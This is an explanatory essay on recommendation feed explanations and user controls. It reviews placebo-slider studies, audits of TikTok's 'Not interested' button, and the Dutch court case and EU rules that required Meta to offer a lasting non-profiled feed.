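The medium version warns the user about this by mentioning other people's habits. It also points to a button and states how long its effect lasts, which few items in *Behind the Feed* did. Only the full version shows that the company changed the order by changing a weight.

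Even the full version describes a toy formula with three predictions. Meta says Facebook's feed ranking considers thousands of signals, so its public description covers only those that generally have the biggest impact. A complete explanation of one real post's ranking could run to many pages, and most readers would learn less from it than from the medium version. They might also trust it less, as the disappointed learners in Kizilcec's experiment did.

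Even the medium version is too long. It has about 50 words, so someone who scrolls past 200 posts a day would have 10,000 words of explanation to read.

How much detail people want also depends on what they can do with it, and the 214 signals are of little use to someone who can't adjust anything. In *Bonsai* (2025), a study of a system that lets people build their own feeds, users broadly understood how their instructions became a feed but had trouble tracing how a given post got in. They asked for finer detail so that they would know what to edit and could trust the system to follow their instructions. Luria's participants skipped technical explanations but liked a mock-up that let them alter the inputs and watch the recommendations change.

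### Layers and requests

The usual compromise is to layer the three versions, with the short one on the post and the others a tap or two away. This solves the space problem and lets readers choose how much to read.

*Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) tested two kinds of explanation in a recommender for computer-science papers. An explanation of a single paper listed the two to four terms that contributed most to its recommendation. An explanation of the whole feed listed the 80 terms most closely related to that user's feed. Users could raise or lower the importance of each term. Some users saw only one kind of explanation at a time, and others saw both together.

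People with explanations of both single papers and the whole feed were more confident that they could say how the feed should change. But the feed-level explanation alone seemed more efficient for spotting papers the system had wrongly included or missed. Each of the two studies had 30 participants, and in the first, the differences were no longer statistically significant after Radensky and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Nine of the 30 people in that study said they had forgotten or rarely used the explanations of single papers, and only one said that of the feed-level explanation, though a flaw in the interface may have contributed.

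The study also found a conflict between faithfulness and control. The most accurate explanations of single papers tended to repeat the same few terms, which left users little to adjust, so the system added some random variety. Users who also had the feed-level list wanted less of this variety, presumably because they could adjust the feed there. This result was statistically weak too. If it holds, layering has an advantage beyond saving space, because designers can focus on making the short reason accurate and put the controls in another layer.

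Controls can also have layers. Luria's participants liked controlling each type of data, but setting each one separately could become tedious. Some suggested a single switch, such as "high privacy, low personalization", which would set everything at once and let users adjust it afterward.

Splitting an explanation into layers does not make people open it, however. If readers opened a second layer as rarely as Blendle's readers opened the first, they would see it about once every 800 articles. They would probably open it more often than that, because people who open one layer are more curious than most. Still, the short version has to be faithful by itself, since many people will read nothing else. If it were misleading, few of its readers would see a correction two taps below.

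Another drawback of explanations on request is that people must first notice something to ask about. Haque and colleagues suggest that users could mark a recommendation as familiar or unfamiliar, and the system could then offer an explanation when they need one. A platform could also automatically show a reason beside posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. This would put explanations where the interviewed Facebook users most wanted them, without adding a caption to every post from friends.

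Neither idea would help with posts the feed leaves out, because users can't ask about a post they don't see. A platform would have to tell users about these posts without being asked, perhaps with a monthly list of the friends whose posts it had shown least.

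## Whether feed controls change the feed, 2018 to 2026

A user who presses "Show less" under a post usually has to keep scrolling to find out whether anything has changed. In *The illusion of control*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2018) studied how people perceive controls whose effects are this hard to judge. They ran an interview study and an online study with an experimental Twitter viewer that had a "popularity" slider. One version of the slider worked, and another was a placebo that ordered the feed randomly. People were more satisfied with their feeds when they had a slider, whether it worked or not.

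When posts didn't match the setting, participants often blamed themselves, whether or not the slider worked. Someone who sets the slider to "popular" and sees an obscure post might decide that they have misunderstood the word. A user who reasons like this is unlikely to complain that the control is broken.

Using the settings on existing social media platforms had little effect on people's satisfaction, and they often improvised instead, for example by scrolling quickly past posts they didn't want. One likely reason the slider did better is that it rearranged the posts in front of them, while many platform settings have no immediate visible effect.

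### A weaker placebo the second time

*Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong* (Hsu, Koshy and colleagues, 2025), which Vaccaro co-wrote, repeated part of the experiment and found a much smaller effect. The 762 American adults who took part came from a survey organisation's panel of households, sampled at random from US addresses. They spent a minute browsing tweets on topics they had picked. Some had a working popularity slider, some had one that acted at random, and some had no slider.

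The largest gap in average satisfaction between any two groups was about 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, whereas the random slider had added about one point in the original study. A follow-up with 123 people who browsed their own Twitter feeds also found only small differences.

The researchers wanted to know why a fake slider would please anyone, and their design separated four possible causes.

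| Possible cause | How they tested it | Result in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
| People expect the slider to improve the feed | Looked at people who used a working or random slider | Slightly more satisfied |
| People enjoy clicking on things | Gave some people a button that only swapped the first two threads | No meaningful effect |
| People like having a control, even if they leave it alone | Looked at people who had a slider but didn't use it | No meaningful effect |
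| A random order is more interesting | Shuffled the feed for people with no slider | No meaningful effect |

Expectation was the best-supported explanation, but its effect was small. Using the random slider raised the estimated chance that a person felt in control from 8 per cent to 12 per cent. Only about 30 per cent of the people who had a control used it, and because they chose to, they may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers did not measure.

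Hsu and colleagues suggest a reason the two studies' results differed. The original viewer displayed only ten posts at a time, so moving even the random slider gave people new posts to read. In the later version, people could scroll through a long feed without touching the slider. If so, part of the original effect wasn't a placebo effect, because the random slider did something useful that wasn't on its label.

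Research outside social media also suggests that people can usually tell when a choice gives them no control. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants who chose between options that made no difference, such as lottery tickets with the same odds. Having a choice rarely made them feel more likely to get what they wanted. But people can also feel more in control for reasons unrelated to ranking. In a preliminary study of TikTok, *Am I in Control?* (Monge Roffarello and De Luca, 2026), users felt more in control when they had to start each video themselves.

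Users can also underestimate their control over a feed. *Designing Usable Controls for Customizable Social Media Feeds* (2025) summarises research on people who try to steer their feeds by strategically liking or ignoring content. They still feel that they have little control, because they can't tell whether their efforts work. Some of those efforts may well be working. Researchers have to measure the feed itself, because asking users how they feel can't show whether a control has no effect or just one that users don't notice.

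### Settings that people don't know about

A control can only help users who find it. In *Awareness, Navigation, and Use of Feed Control Settings Online* (2020), Hsu, Vaccaro and colleagues catalogued 481 settings on large social media and search sites, including 120 on Facebook and 20 on Instagram. They then tested people's knowledge of Facebook's settings, using a broad definition of a feed that included notifications, private messages and advertisements.

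In an online survey, 75 people said whether they thought each of 35 Facebook settings existed. Twenty-four of the settings were real. The average participant got 23 answers right, one fewer than someone would get by answering "it exists" every time. On a measure that gives no credit for repeating one answer, 38 of the 75 did no better than chance. They may still have known something, because 35 questions are too few to distinguish modest knowledge from guessing. Facebook did have settings for personalised ads, but many participants doubted that any existed.

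Participants who spent more time on Facebook, or who had managed social media for a job, were more confident in their answers but no more accurate.

The researchers also interviewed 36 Facebook users in and around Champaign-Urbana and St Louis in 2019. Each participant got six tasks, with one to three minutes for each, and could search Google for help. Only one task, giving a friend priority in the News Feed, concerned the ranking of posts. The others were to turn off message sounds, turn off birthday notifications, block event invitations from one friend, stop ads based on profile information, and delete the account. Every participant struggled with at least one task.

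Most of the trouble came from people looking for settings in reasonable but wrong places. Many looked for birthday notifications under "Events". Others went to a friend's profile to block that friend's invitations. During the study, Facebook was replacing its notification settings page. Turning off message sounds took an average of 34 seconds for people with the old page and 73 seconds for those with the new one. The switch did the same thing in both versions, but Facebook had moved it under a heading called "Browser".

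Some participants found a setting but misunderstood it. Ten chose to deactivate their account when the task was to delete it permanently, and eight of them thought that deactivating it would delete it permanently. Four people who wanted to stop ads based on their profiles instead switched off ads based on data from Facebook's partners. Facebook explained that setting in more than 150 words of dense prose.

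The interviewers then guided participants through the settings, and 33 of 35 changed at least one. Twenty removed an advertising interest that Facebook had inferred about them. This suggests that people leave many settings alone because they haven't seen them, though an interviewer asking about each setting probably encourages changes. The result also fits the FeedVis follow-up, in which some people began using feed settings for the first time.

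People's accounts of which controls they have used are also unreliable. Eighty-six per cent of participants had unfollowed someone, but one who claimed never to do so found several names on their list of unfollowed people, and another was surprised to find their mother on theirs. In the survey behind Pew Research Center's *Many Facebook users don't understand how the site's news feed works*, notable shares of users said they had not actively tried to influence their feeds. Some of them had probably unfollowed people and forgotten, or did not think of unfollowing as influencing the feed.

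### Testing YouTube's buttons

*How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2023) pointed out that researchers knew much more about how common unwanted videos were on YouTube than about whether its buttons removed them. Earlier sock-puppet audits had mostly tried to change recommendations by watching other videos. In one, accounts got fewer conspiracy videos after watching many that debunked conspiracy theories. In another, accounts balanced a politically one-sided feed by watching many videos from the other side. But few people would watch hours of videos just to correct their recommendations.

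YouTube has buttons meant to change what it recommends, including "Not interested" and "Don't recommend channel". In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested such controls in a field experiment with volunteers. Of the controls tested, "Don't recommend channel" led to suggestions that were the least similar to the videos people had rejected.

Liu, Wu and Resnick used scripted accounts instead, and acknowledged that a field experiment with real users is more realistic. The same button may well look more effective in a scripted test, because a script can have one interest and reject it every time, while volunteers have long histories and keep watching other things between presses. Whether a control appears to work also depends on the measure. Blocking one of the 30 cookery channels that YouTube suggests removes that channel, which counts as a success if the aim is to avoid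 that cook. But if the user wants no more cookery videos, the other 29 channels can still fill the page with recipes.

### Two hundred videos at a time on TikTok

The most detailed recent test of a feed control is *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which examines how quickly TikTok's For You feed picks up an interest and how well users can then get rid of it. The researchers ran scripted accounts on simulated Android phones because most people use TikTok's mobile app and earlier audits had mainly used its website.

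The researchers also found a way to copy one account's viewing history onto new accounts, so that several accounts could start with the same past and differ only in what they did next. This comes close to the counterfactual test that outsiders otherwise can't run. As a check, the researchers compared four copies with their original and found no statistical difference in how many cooking videos TikTok had queued for them.

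The experiment covered cooking, fitness and sports betting. A language model classified each video as on or off topic using its description, hashtags and similar details. Its labels matched those of human raters about 94 to 96 per cent of the time, but it missed about a fifth of the cooking videos, so the real numbers for cooking were probably higher than reported.

In the first phase, an account searched for its topic and watched 25 results. It then went through 200 videos in the For You feed, watching those on the topic to the end and skipping the rest within two seconds. A baseline account skipped everything.

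| Topic | On-topic videos out of 200, interested account | On-topic videos out of 200, baseline account |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 89 | 17 |
| Sports betting | 89 | 3 |
| Fitness | 76 | 3 |

TikTok's software quickly detected all three interests. Betting videos were rare in the baseline account's feed but made up almost half the feed of an account that watched them.

In the second phase, the researchers used copies of the interested account to try to remove the topic from the feed. They first ran a smaller test on cooking, with two accounts for each type of behaviour and 200 videos per account.

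| What the accounts did with cooking videos | Cooking videos as a share of the feed | Average number per 200 videos |
|---|---|---|
| Kept watching them | 30.5% | 61 |
| Skipped them | 16% | 32 |
| Watched them, then pressed "Not interested" | 4.75% | 9.5 |

Skipping removed nearly half of the cooking videos, and pressing "Not interested" removed about five in six. The two accounts that pressed the button ended up with statistically no more cooking videos than accounts that had never shown an interest in cooking. The two accounts received 19 cooking videos between them, so each pressed the button only about ten times.

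These numbers may understate the button's effect. The accounts watched each cooking video before rejecting it, which sent an implicit signal in favour of cooking, but the explicit rejection outweighed it. A person who presses the button as soon as a video starts would send a more consistent signal, though the experiment did not test this.

The larger experiment had five runs for each topic, and its results were less consistent. "Not interested" reduced content on the topic significantly more than skipping did in three cooking runs, three fitness runs and four betting runs. In the other five runs, the two methods did not differ significantly. A user who tried both might reasonably conclude that the button works no better than skipping.

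The button is also hard to find. Users have to press and hold on the video or open the "Share" menu, which is an odd place to look for a way to see less of something. Skipping is easier because it takes one swipe and every user already knows how to do it, but it often has less effect on the feed.

### When the topic comes back

The third phase tested what happens when an account changes its behaviour again. For each method, one account carried on rejecting the topic for another 200 videos, while its twin resumed watching videos on the topic to the end. Kaplan and colleagues counted a "relapse" if the account that resumed watching received significantly more videos on the topic than the one that kept rejecting it.

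| Topic | Returned after skipping | Returned after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |
| All topics | 11 of 15 runs | 5 of 15 runs |

The effects of "Not interested" were more durable than those of skipping, but renewed watching could undo either. The test for a relapse was strict, so the table may understate how often the topic returned. If an account that kept rejecting cooking saw 10 cooking videos out of 200, its twin had to see at least 25 to count as a relapse. A rise from 10 to 24 would not have counted, although a user would surely notice it.

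Betting came back least often. TikTok's special rules for gambling content may have played a part, but a simpler explanation is that an account that had successfully rejected betting may have had very few chances to watch it again. An account can show renewed interest only in videos that TikTok shows it, and the baseline accounts in the first phase received 17 cooking videos but only three about betting. With five runs per topic, the difference could also be partly chance.

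Whether any of this is a failure of control depends on what the user wants. Suppose someone tires of baking videos in the spring, rejects them, and takes up baking again in December. If they then watch a few baking videos to the end, they will probably be glad to get more. If TikTok kept hiding these videos because of a button they pressed eight months earlier, they could reasonably complain that the app was ignoring them.

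Suppose someone who is trying to stop gambling presses "Not interested" on every betting video for a week, then one evening watches one all the way through. The word "relapse" suits this person much better than it suits the baker. If the feed responds by bringing back the betting videos, it gives the lapse more weight than the considered decision to press "Not interested".

The scripted accounts can't show which case is more common, because they have no wishes. The researchers could observe only that watching sometimes overrode an earlier explicit signal. Letting watching override the signal is a reasonable default for cake videos, but a bad one for betting videos, or for diet videos when the user has an eating disorder. The user knows which kind of topic it is, but the button gives them no way to indicate this.

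A platform could honor an explicit request until the user cancels it. This would protect the gambler, but people forget what they have asked for, as the participant with the unfollowed mother did, and a forgotten request could shape a feed for years. Alternatively, the app could ask after the third betting video, "You asked for fewer of these. Do you want them back?" The baker could say yes with one tap, and the gambler would be reminded of their own decision at a useful moment.

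The experiment also left out a common situation, in which a user stops pressing "Not interested" and just skips videos on the topic. Accounts that had pressed the button either kept pressing it or started watching the topic again. The experiment therefore can't show whether the button's effect fades by itself, which matters to anyone hoping to be finished with a topic. Northeastern Global News' *Is TikTok listening to your 'Not Interested' requests?* reports that topics may reappear within minutes once users stop clicking, but in the study, the accounts whose topics returned had also begun watching them again.

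### Do real users move their feeds?

The scripted accounts in the TikTok audit had a single interest and never replaced it with another. Kaplan and colleagues say that real users may not get the same results, and that a statistically significant change might still fall short of what a user wanted.

*Counting How the Seconds Count* (Masood, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) studied viewing histories donated by 100 TikTok users. Nearly all the users were aged 18 to 34, and their histories typically covered about six months. They saw 332 videos a day on average, so the 200 videos in each phase of the TikTok audit amount to less than an average day's viewing.

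The researchers used an AI model to convert the content of 2.65 million videos into sets of numbers, so they could calculate how similar any two videos were. They also sorted the videos into 100 groups, such as people talking to the camera while cooking. When 22 volunteers compared a pair of videos from the same group with a pair from different groups, they picked the more similar pair 85 per cent of the time.

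For more than 83,000 likes, Masood and colleagues compared the liked video with the videos that came just before and after it. The later videos were less similar to the liked video than the earlier ones, although many users believe that liking a video immediately brings more like it. On the researchers' scale, two gaming videos were 28 units apart, and a gaming video and a concert video were about 57 apart. The ten videos after a like were on average 4.6 units further from the liked video than the ten before it. When the comparison covered 100 videos in each direction, the difference fell to 0.35 units. The pattern was the same for shares.

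Masood and colleagues conclude that likes and shares do little to change what TikTok shows next. They suggest the pattern may arise because a run of similar videos puts people in the mood to like one, or because TikTok's software tries out different material after a like.

The data fit the conclusion but don't prove it. TikTok might show a user four baking videos in a row, and the user might like the fourth just before the feed moves to other topics, as it would have done anyway. The three videos before the like would then resemble the liked video and the next ten would not, even if the like made baking videos more likely the next day. To find out what a like does, researchers would have to compare the feed with what TikTok would have shown without the like. Kaplan and colleagues' copied accounts allow that kind of comparison, which can't be made from a donated history.

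The two studies are compatible because one measured the effect of treating every video on a topic the same way for 200 videos, and the other looked at what followed single likes in a varied history. A steady habit can shift a feed even if no single action has a visible effect. The 2025 audit by Mosnar and colleagues also found that watching had more influence than liking or following. But the donated data can't confirm the main result about control, because Masood and colleagues did not test skipping or "Not interested".

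Their other results help to explain why users find controls so hard to judge. On a typical day, a donor spent about half of their viewing time on five of the 100 groups of videos. The next day, about four of those five were different. Because these groups were picked by viewing time, the changes reflect donors' own choices as well as TikTok's. Someone who presses "Not interested" and sees less of a topic the next day may therefore credit the button with a change that would have happened anyway, or wrongly blame it if the topic returns later in the week.

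Users may also fail to notice a control that works. In another part of the study, the researchers secretly removed some videos from participants' feeds during a ten-minute session. Participants rated the session as less engaging than a normal one when 30 per cent of the videos were missing, but their ratings didn't differ significantly when 5 per cent were missing. Only 21 people were in the 5 per cent group, and the researchers removed videos at random, whereas a person who hates a topic would be watching for it. Still, a button that removed unwanted videos making up 5 per cent of a feed could work as intended without making the feed feel different.

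### A true reason and a weak control

This limits what even an accurate explanation can achieve. Suppose TikTok's explanation panel correctly tells a user that a cooking video appeared because they watched similar videos. The obvious response is to stop watching them. In the cooking test, that would have left about 32 cooking videos in every 200, roughly twice as many as an account with no interest in cooking received.

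Users could reach a better control by holding a finger on the screen until a menu appeared, but the explanation "You watched similar videos" doesn't mention it. The explanation gives only a cause, so users have to work out the remedy, and those who think of the opposite of watching will skip the video. Facebook's 2019 menu had an advantage here because it put shortcuts to controls beside the reasons, although a shortcut doesn't show how well a control works.

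An explanation could cover this in a few more words. Here is an invented one that draws on the audit's results:

> You've watched 12 cooking videos to the end this week. You can see fewer by pressing "Not interested" on the next few, which usually works better than skipping. If you start watching cooking videos again, they may come back.

The explanation gives the cause, the control, its strength compared with the easy alternative, and what would undo it. The company would have to keep the explanation up to date, since the button's strength could change.

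The last sentence would matter most to someone avoiding a harmful topic, because it would warn them that watching one betting video out of curiosity could cancel a week of using the control. But they would still have to resist every video that gets through, so a control with longer-lasting effects would help them more than a better explanation.

Companies may be reluctant to be so specific, because outsiders can test a definite promise. Piotr Sapiezynski, a researcher on the TikTok audit, told Northeastern Global News that a button that doesn't do what it offers to do violates the Digital Services Act. TikTok had not responded to the outlet's request for comment when the article appeared. His argument is difficult to apply to "Not interested" because the label describes the user's attitude without specifying how many videos will disappear, or for how long.

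## European law moves from disclosure to a lasting choice, 2022 to 2026

The Digital Services Act sets general rules for feeds, most relevantly in Articles 25, 27 and 38. It does not specify details such as how many videos a "Not interested" button has to remove. The EU adopted the law in October 2022. It has applied to the largest platforms since 2023 and in full since February 2024. A platform counts as very large if it has at least 45 million users a month in the EU, as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube do (Söderlund, Engström and colleagues, *Regulating high-reach AI*, 2024).

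| Article | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | Online platforms | An interface that does not deceive or manipulate users, or otherwise impair their ability to make free and informed decisions |
| 27 | Online platforms | The main parameters of the ranking, in plain language, in the terms and conditions. If there are several ranking options, a direct and easy way to switch between them at any time |
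| 38 | Very large platforms | At least one option for each recommender system that is not based on profiling |

Article 27 requires an explanation in the terms and conditions, which are the same for everyone, so Facebook could comply without telling a user why the neighbour's parking complaint was in their feed. The rule for advertisements is stricter. Majella Votta points out in a master's thesis at Maastricht University, *Autonomy in the Age of Transparency* (2026), that Article 26 requires an explanation of why a particular user was shown a particular ad.

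Still, Article 27 requires platforms to name the most significant criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance, not just list signals. This is close to what Selbst and Barocas thought people need to judge a rule.

Few users are likely to read such an explanation, though. Votta cites the legal scholar Busch, who sees lawmakers' decision to put the disclosures in terms and conditions as a sign that they doubted users would engage with them. In 2024, Reviglio and Fabbri's *Navigating the Digital Services Act* found that Instagram's and TikTok's terms only linked to their explanations, which may not satisfy Article 27. Reviglio and Fabbri thought the companies had applied the duty to explain but neglected the duty to give users control, and they warned of "transparency washing".

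Article 27 requires a platform to let users switch between ranking options only if it has more than one, and only very large platforms must have a second. A smaller platform that ranks every feed by profiling can explain this in its terms and offer no alternative.

Even on a very large platform, a user who dislikes the weight on comments can leave the profiled feed, but Article 38 doesn't entitle them to a profiled feed with a different weight. Someone who wants fewer parking complaints may also have to give up the recommended recipes they enjoy.

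### A choice that kept resetting

Meta had offered chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram since March 2022, but Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, thought they were too hard to find and impossible to keep selected. In April 2025 it and other European organisations complained to the Irish regulator (Golunova, 2025, *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right*). When talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom sued the company in Amsterdam. With Dutch parliamentary elections due on 29 October, it asked for a fast-track ruling.

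An extract from the summons, Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), describes how the apps worked at the time. On Android phones, Instagram displayed its logo with no hint that tapping it would reveal other feeds. Facebook users had to go to a separate menu. Whatever they chose, the profiled feed came back when they closed and reopened the app. They also had to return to the profiled feed to read their direct messages.

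FeedVis participants who knew about the filtering averaged 27 visits a day. At that rate, a person who always wanted the chronological feed would have had to select it again after each reset, almost 10,000 times a year.

On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta was breaking the law. The judge went through the apps screen by screen. CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* summarises the results.

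| Screen | Easy enough to switch? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and web | Yes | Users could switch directly from "For You" to "Following" |
| Instagram home on Android, and Instagram's short videos (Reels) | No | The switch was behind a logo or label, or appeared only after a swipe |
| Facebook home | No | Users had to go through a menu |
| Facebook comments | Yes | Users could change "Most relevant" to "Latest" |
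| Facebook Reels | No | There was no non-profiled option |

The judge reasoned that users choose a non-profiled feed deliberately and don't cancel that choice by moving from the home page to Reels. Meta's apps reset the feed when users made that move, so anyone who wanted to keep it had to choose it repeatedly. The judge thought it plausible that this would lead to "choice fatigue". Article 27 requires that users be able to select a preferred option, and the judge held that an option they must keep reselecting doesn't meet that requirement. The judge also held that the resets breached Article 25 because they interfered with users' autonomy.

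In its finding about fatigue, the court judged the design and did not measure how many people had given up. It also did not matter whether Meta meant to tire people out. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025) quotes the law's description of such "dark patterns", which covers practices that impair people's choices "either on purpose or in effect".

Bits of Freedom had less success with its complaints about Meta's explanations. It argued that Meta's account of the ranking was several clicks away from the terms and conditions, named only some of the signals in vague language, and omitted their relative importance. It also wanted on-screen labels such as "Profiled". The court declined to order labels, pop-ups or fuller disclosure in a fast-track case, which does not mean that it found Meta's explanations adequate. The order gave Dutch users a lasting way to opt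 out of the profiled feed, but no better explanation of how that feed worked.

### From the ruling to the apps

The court gave Meta two weeks to make users' choices persist and to make the switch easy to reach. Meta would owe Bits of Freedom €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. Meta announced an appeal and said it had already made substantial changes, according to Agence Europe's *Dutch courts require Meta to offer a news feed*.

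Meta had told the court that the work would take at least six to twelve months and that any order should lapse after the elections. Fabbri, in *Ineffective by design*, concludes from these two arguments that Meta did not intend to comply at all. That goes a bit far, since lawyers often make arguments that are incompatible in practice. But Meta introduced the changes on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling and much sooner than it had estimated.

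On 28 October 2025 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended enforcement until the end of the year. Meta had argued that the changes affected the core of its systems, needed privacy and security checks, and required approval from Apple and Google. The judges accepted that a quicker temporary fix would carry greater risks and save little time. Dutch users therefore had no enforceable right to the new interface during the elections on 29 October, although the elections had been a major reason for the short deadline.

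About 4 per cent of users did not get the changes in January. Meta said it was still finding bugs and that these users would have to wait until mid-March. According to the summons, Facebook has about 9.9 million users in the Netherlands, so if the same share applied to Facebook alone, roughly 400,000 of them were still waiting.

Shortly before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the law. It still disagreed and planned to contest the finding in full proceedings. The judgment of 10 March 2026 therefore mostly concerned urgency and penalties. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) upheld the orders, but this adds only limited support to the reasoning on choice fatigue, because Meta had stopped disputing that part.

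The appeal judges ruled on one design question, which was whether the small "v" beside "For You" on iPhones made it clear enough that other feeds existed. Bits of Freedom argued that it was too obscure, but the court thought it plausible that users would recognise a common symbol for a drop-down menu. The judges cited no evidence from a usability test in their judgment. A test would have been useful, because people in the 2020 study of Facebook struggled to find settings.

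The court also raised the ceiling on the penalty payments from €5 million to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old ceiling after 50 days, which the judges thought too weak an incentive. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. The €10 million is the most Meta could owe under the order, not a fine it has paid. How much it owes, if anything, depends on what counts as delay. The total is about €500,000 if only the first days of January count, and around €7 million if the weeks when 4 per cent of users still had the old interface count, though the higher ceiling might not apply to days before the court set it.

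In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly but will not re-examine the facts. The case was still pending on 26 August 2026, when the group published *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's"). After months of testing the apps, the group reported that Meta now appeared to comply with all of the court's orders. This is fairly strong evidence of compliance, because it comes from Meta's opponent. The two sides were still discussing whether Meta had made every change on time.

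The testing was hard because Meta introduced the changes in stages and often showed different versions of a screen to different groups of users to find out which worked best. When the testers saw an old screen, they couldn't tell whether they had found a bug, an experiment or a breach of the order.

### The rest of Europe

The Dutch order covers only users in the Netherlands. Fabbri warns that if Meta wins in the Supreme Court, it may switch their feeds back to the version used elsewhere in the EU. Meta maintains that the European Commission and European regulators should handle the issue, not national courts. In an answer published by Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government told parliament that the ruling did not create a stricter national standard, but that the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the law means.

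On 5 May 2026 Ireland's media regulator opened two investigations into Facebook and Instagram, announced in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026). They will examine whether users can reach and change their feed options directly and easily, and whether the interfaces manipulate people away from the non-profiled feed. Meta's European company is based in Ireland, and a breach could lead to a fine of up to 6 per cent of turnover. Meta denied breaking the law, according to Brandstätter's *Meta under two Irish DSA probes over recommenders, interface design* (2026).

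On 17 September 2026 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted its final *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (the GDPR is the EU's general data protection law). The guidelines advise platforms to present feed options equally, avoid nudging users towards the one based on profiling, and honour users' choice.

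Unlike the Dutch orders, they also state that a platform should stop collecting and processing personal data to profile a user while the non-profiled option is on. Suppose someone uses the chronological feed for six months and lingers on every post about a friend's divorce. If the platform keeps profiling them, their choice changes what they see without limiting what the company learns, and the profiled feed may show them many posts from divorce lawyers when they return to it. If profiling stops, they return to a six-month-old profile, which protects their privacy better but may make the feed less well tailored for the first few days.

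The Board also could not rule out that recommending certain content counts as an automated "decision" about a person under the GDPR, especially when it can have serious consequences for them. The GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of such decisions. Data protection law might therefore require a more user-specific explanation than Article 27 does for a few recommendations, though a recommended complaint about parking would be very unlikely to qualify. The Board's guidelines also don't bind the courts.

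### Tools that are easy to dismiss

In 2026 the European Commission, which supervises the largest platforms, focused on a different part of the law, the duty to assess and reduce risks. Its findings so far are preliminary, so the companies can examine the evidence and respond before it decides. The findings are relevant here because the Commission judged tools that leave the work to users.

In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's screen-time tools did not seem to help people reduce their use, because they were easy to dismiss and added little friction. Parental controls might not work either, since parents need time and skill to set them up. TikTok would need to change the basic design of its service, including its recommender system, according to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026). The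 law firm Matheson reports that TikTok signalled it would challenge the findings.

The Commission asked whether people who had a reminder to stop scrolling used the app less. This is a more demanding standard than asking whether a control exists, because a reminder can work as labelled, appearing on time and disappearing when the user taps it, without reducing use.

The Commission reached similar preliminary findings on Meta in July. Fabbri quotes its view that Meta had not adequately assessed how features such as highly personalised recommendations on Instagram and Facebook strengthen the urge to keep scrolling. In November the Commission turned to the content of TikTok's For You feed. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which the feed recommends more of whatever a user interacts with, including videos about sadness, isolation or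 body image. Kaplan and colleagues measured the same tendency in their TikTok audit.

An explanation does little to help someone in a rabbit hole. "You watched similar videos" would be accurate, but the person may already know it. They could switch to a non-profiled feed, but that takes self-control, which the Commission suspects TikTok's design wears down. If the findings stand, TikTok may have to change the profiled feed itself, which would also help people who never open the settings menu.

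### How many people switch

It is hard to judge what the Dutch victory achieved without knowing how many people use the chronological feed. In October 2025, DLA Piper wondered whether users would move to it or whether the profiled feed would remain more popular. Fabbri raises much the same question at the end of an article written after the July findings. In August 2025, the Commission invited bids for research on how users interact with recommender systems, including how often they switch to a non-profiled option.

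Court documents show that about 96 per cent of Dutch users could make the choice from January 2026, but they do not record how many did. The closest evidence from earlier research is the FeedVis follow-up, in which 13 of 30 people said they had started using feed settings. FeedVis had shown them what Facebook hid, so the share among ordinary users is probably much lower.

Any published figure on use of the chronological feed would need careful reading. If 8 per cent of users tried the feed and a quarter of those still used it a month later, a company could truthfully report that either 8 or 2 per cent had chosen it. Figures from before 2026 would also be misleading, because the resets ended every visit to the chronological feed whether or not the user wanted to leave.

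A low figure could be because people prefer the profiled feed, don't know about the other one, or tried it and missed something. Bits of Freedom (2025) complained that the alternative feed lacked direct access to features such as messages. Neither court ordered Meta to fix this, because the group had not attached a specific demand to this complaint. If a chronological feed is less convenient for reasons unrelated to its order, its popularity is a poor measure of what people think of the order.

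Meta may be able to separate some of these causes. For about two months, most Dutch users had a switch that was easy to find and kept its setting, while 4 per cent had the old interface. If Meta chose the 4 per cent roughly at random, comparing the two groups would show how much the redesign increased use of the chronological feed. Outsiders don't have the data for this comparison.

### Can explanation protect autonomy?

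Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether duties to explain can do much for users. Matteo Fabbri is among the more hopeful. His doctoral thesis, *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (2026), examines how transparency and control together could let users redirect platforms' influence on them. The act's preamble supports this pairing, stating that users should be appropriately informed about how recommender systems affect what they see and should be able to influence it.

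The best argument for this position is that a right to a working control can be enforced. It is hard to establish whether an explanation has made someone more autonomous, but anyone can check whether Instagram keeps their choice of feed by closing and reopening the app, as Bits of Freedom did many times. A few lines of law, backed by a daily penalty, were enough for this small organisation to get two apps changed for millions of people.

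Votta is much more sceptical. She accepts that transparency is necessary to hold platforms to account, but argues that it can't secure autonomy while platforms earn their money from surveillance and attention. Disclosure gives users knowledge they often can't act on. It may also overload them, and it makes them responsible for managing the system when they have neither the time nor the skill. The company can then cite its disclosures as proof that it has done enough. Votta draws here on the legal scholar Paddy Leerssen, who suggests that transparency rules may serve as a pretext for avoiding stricter duties.

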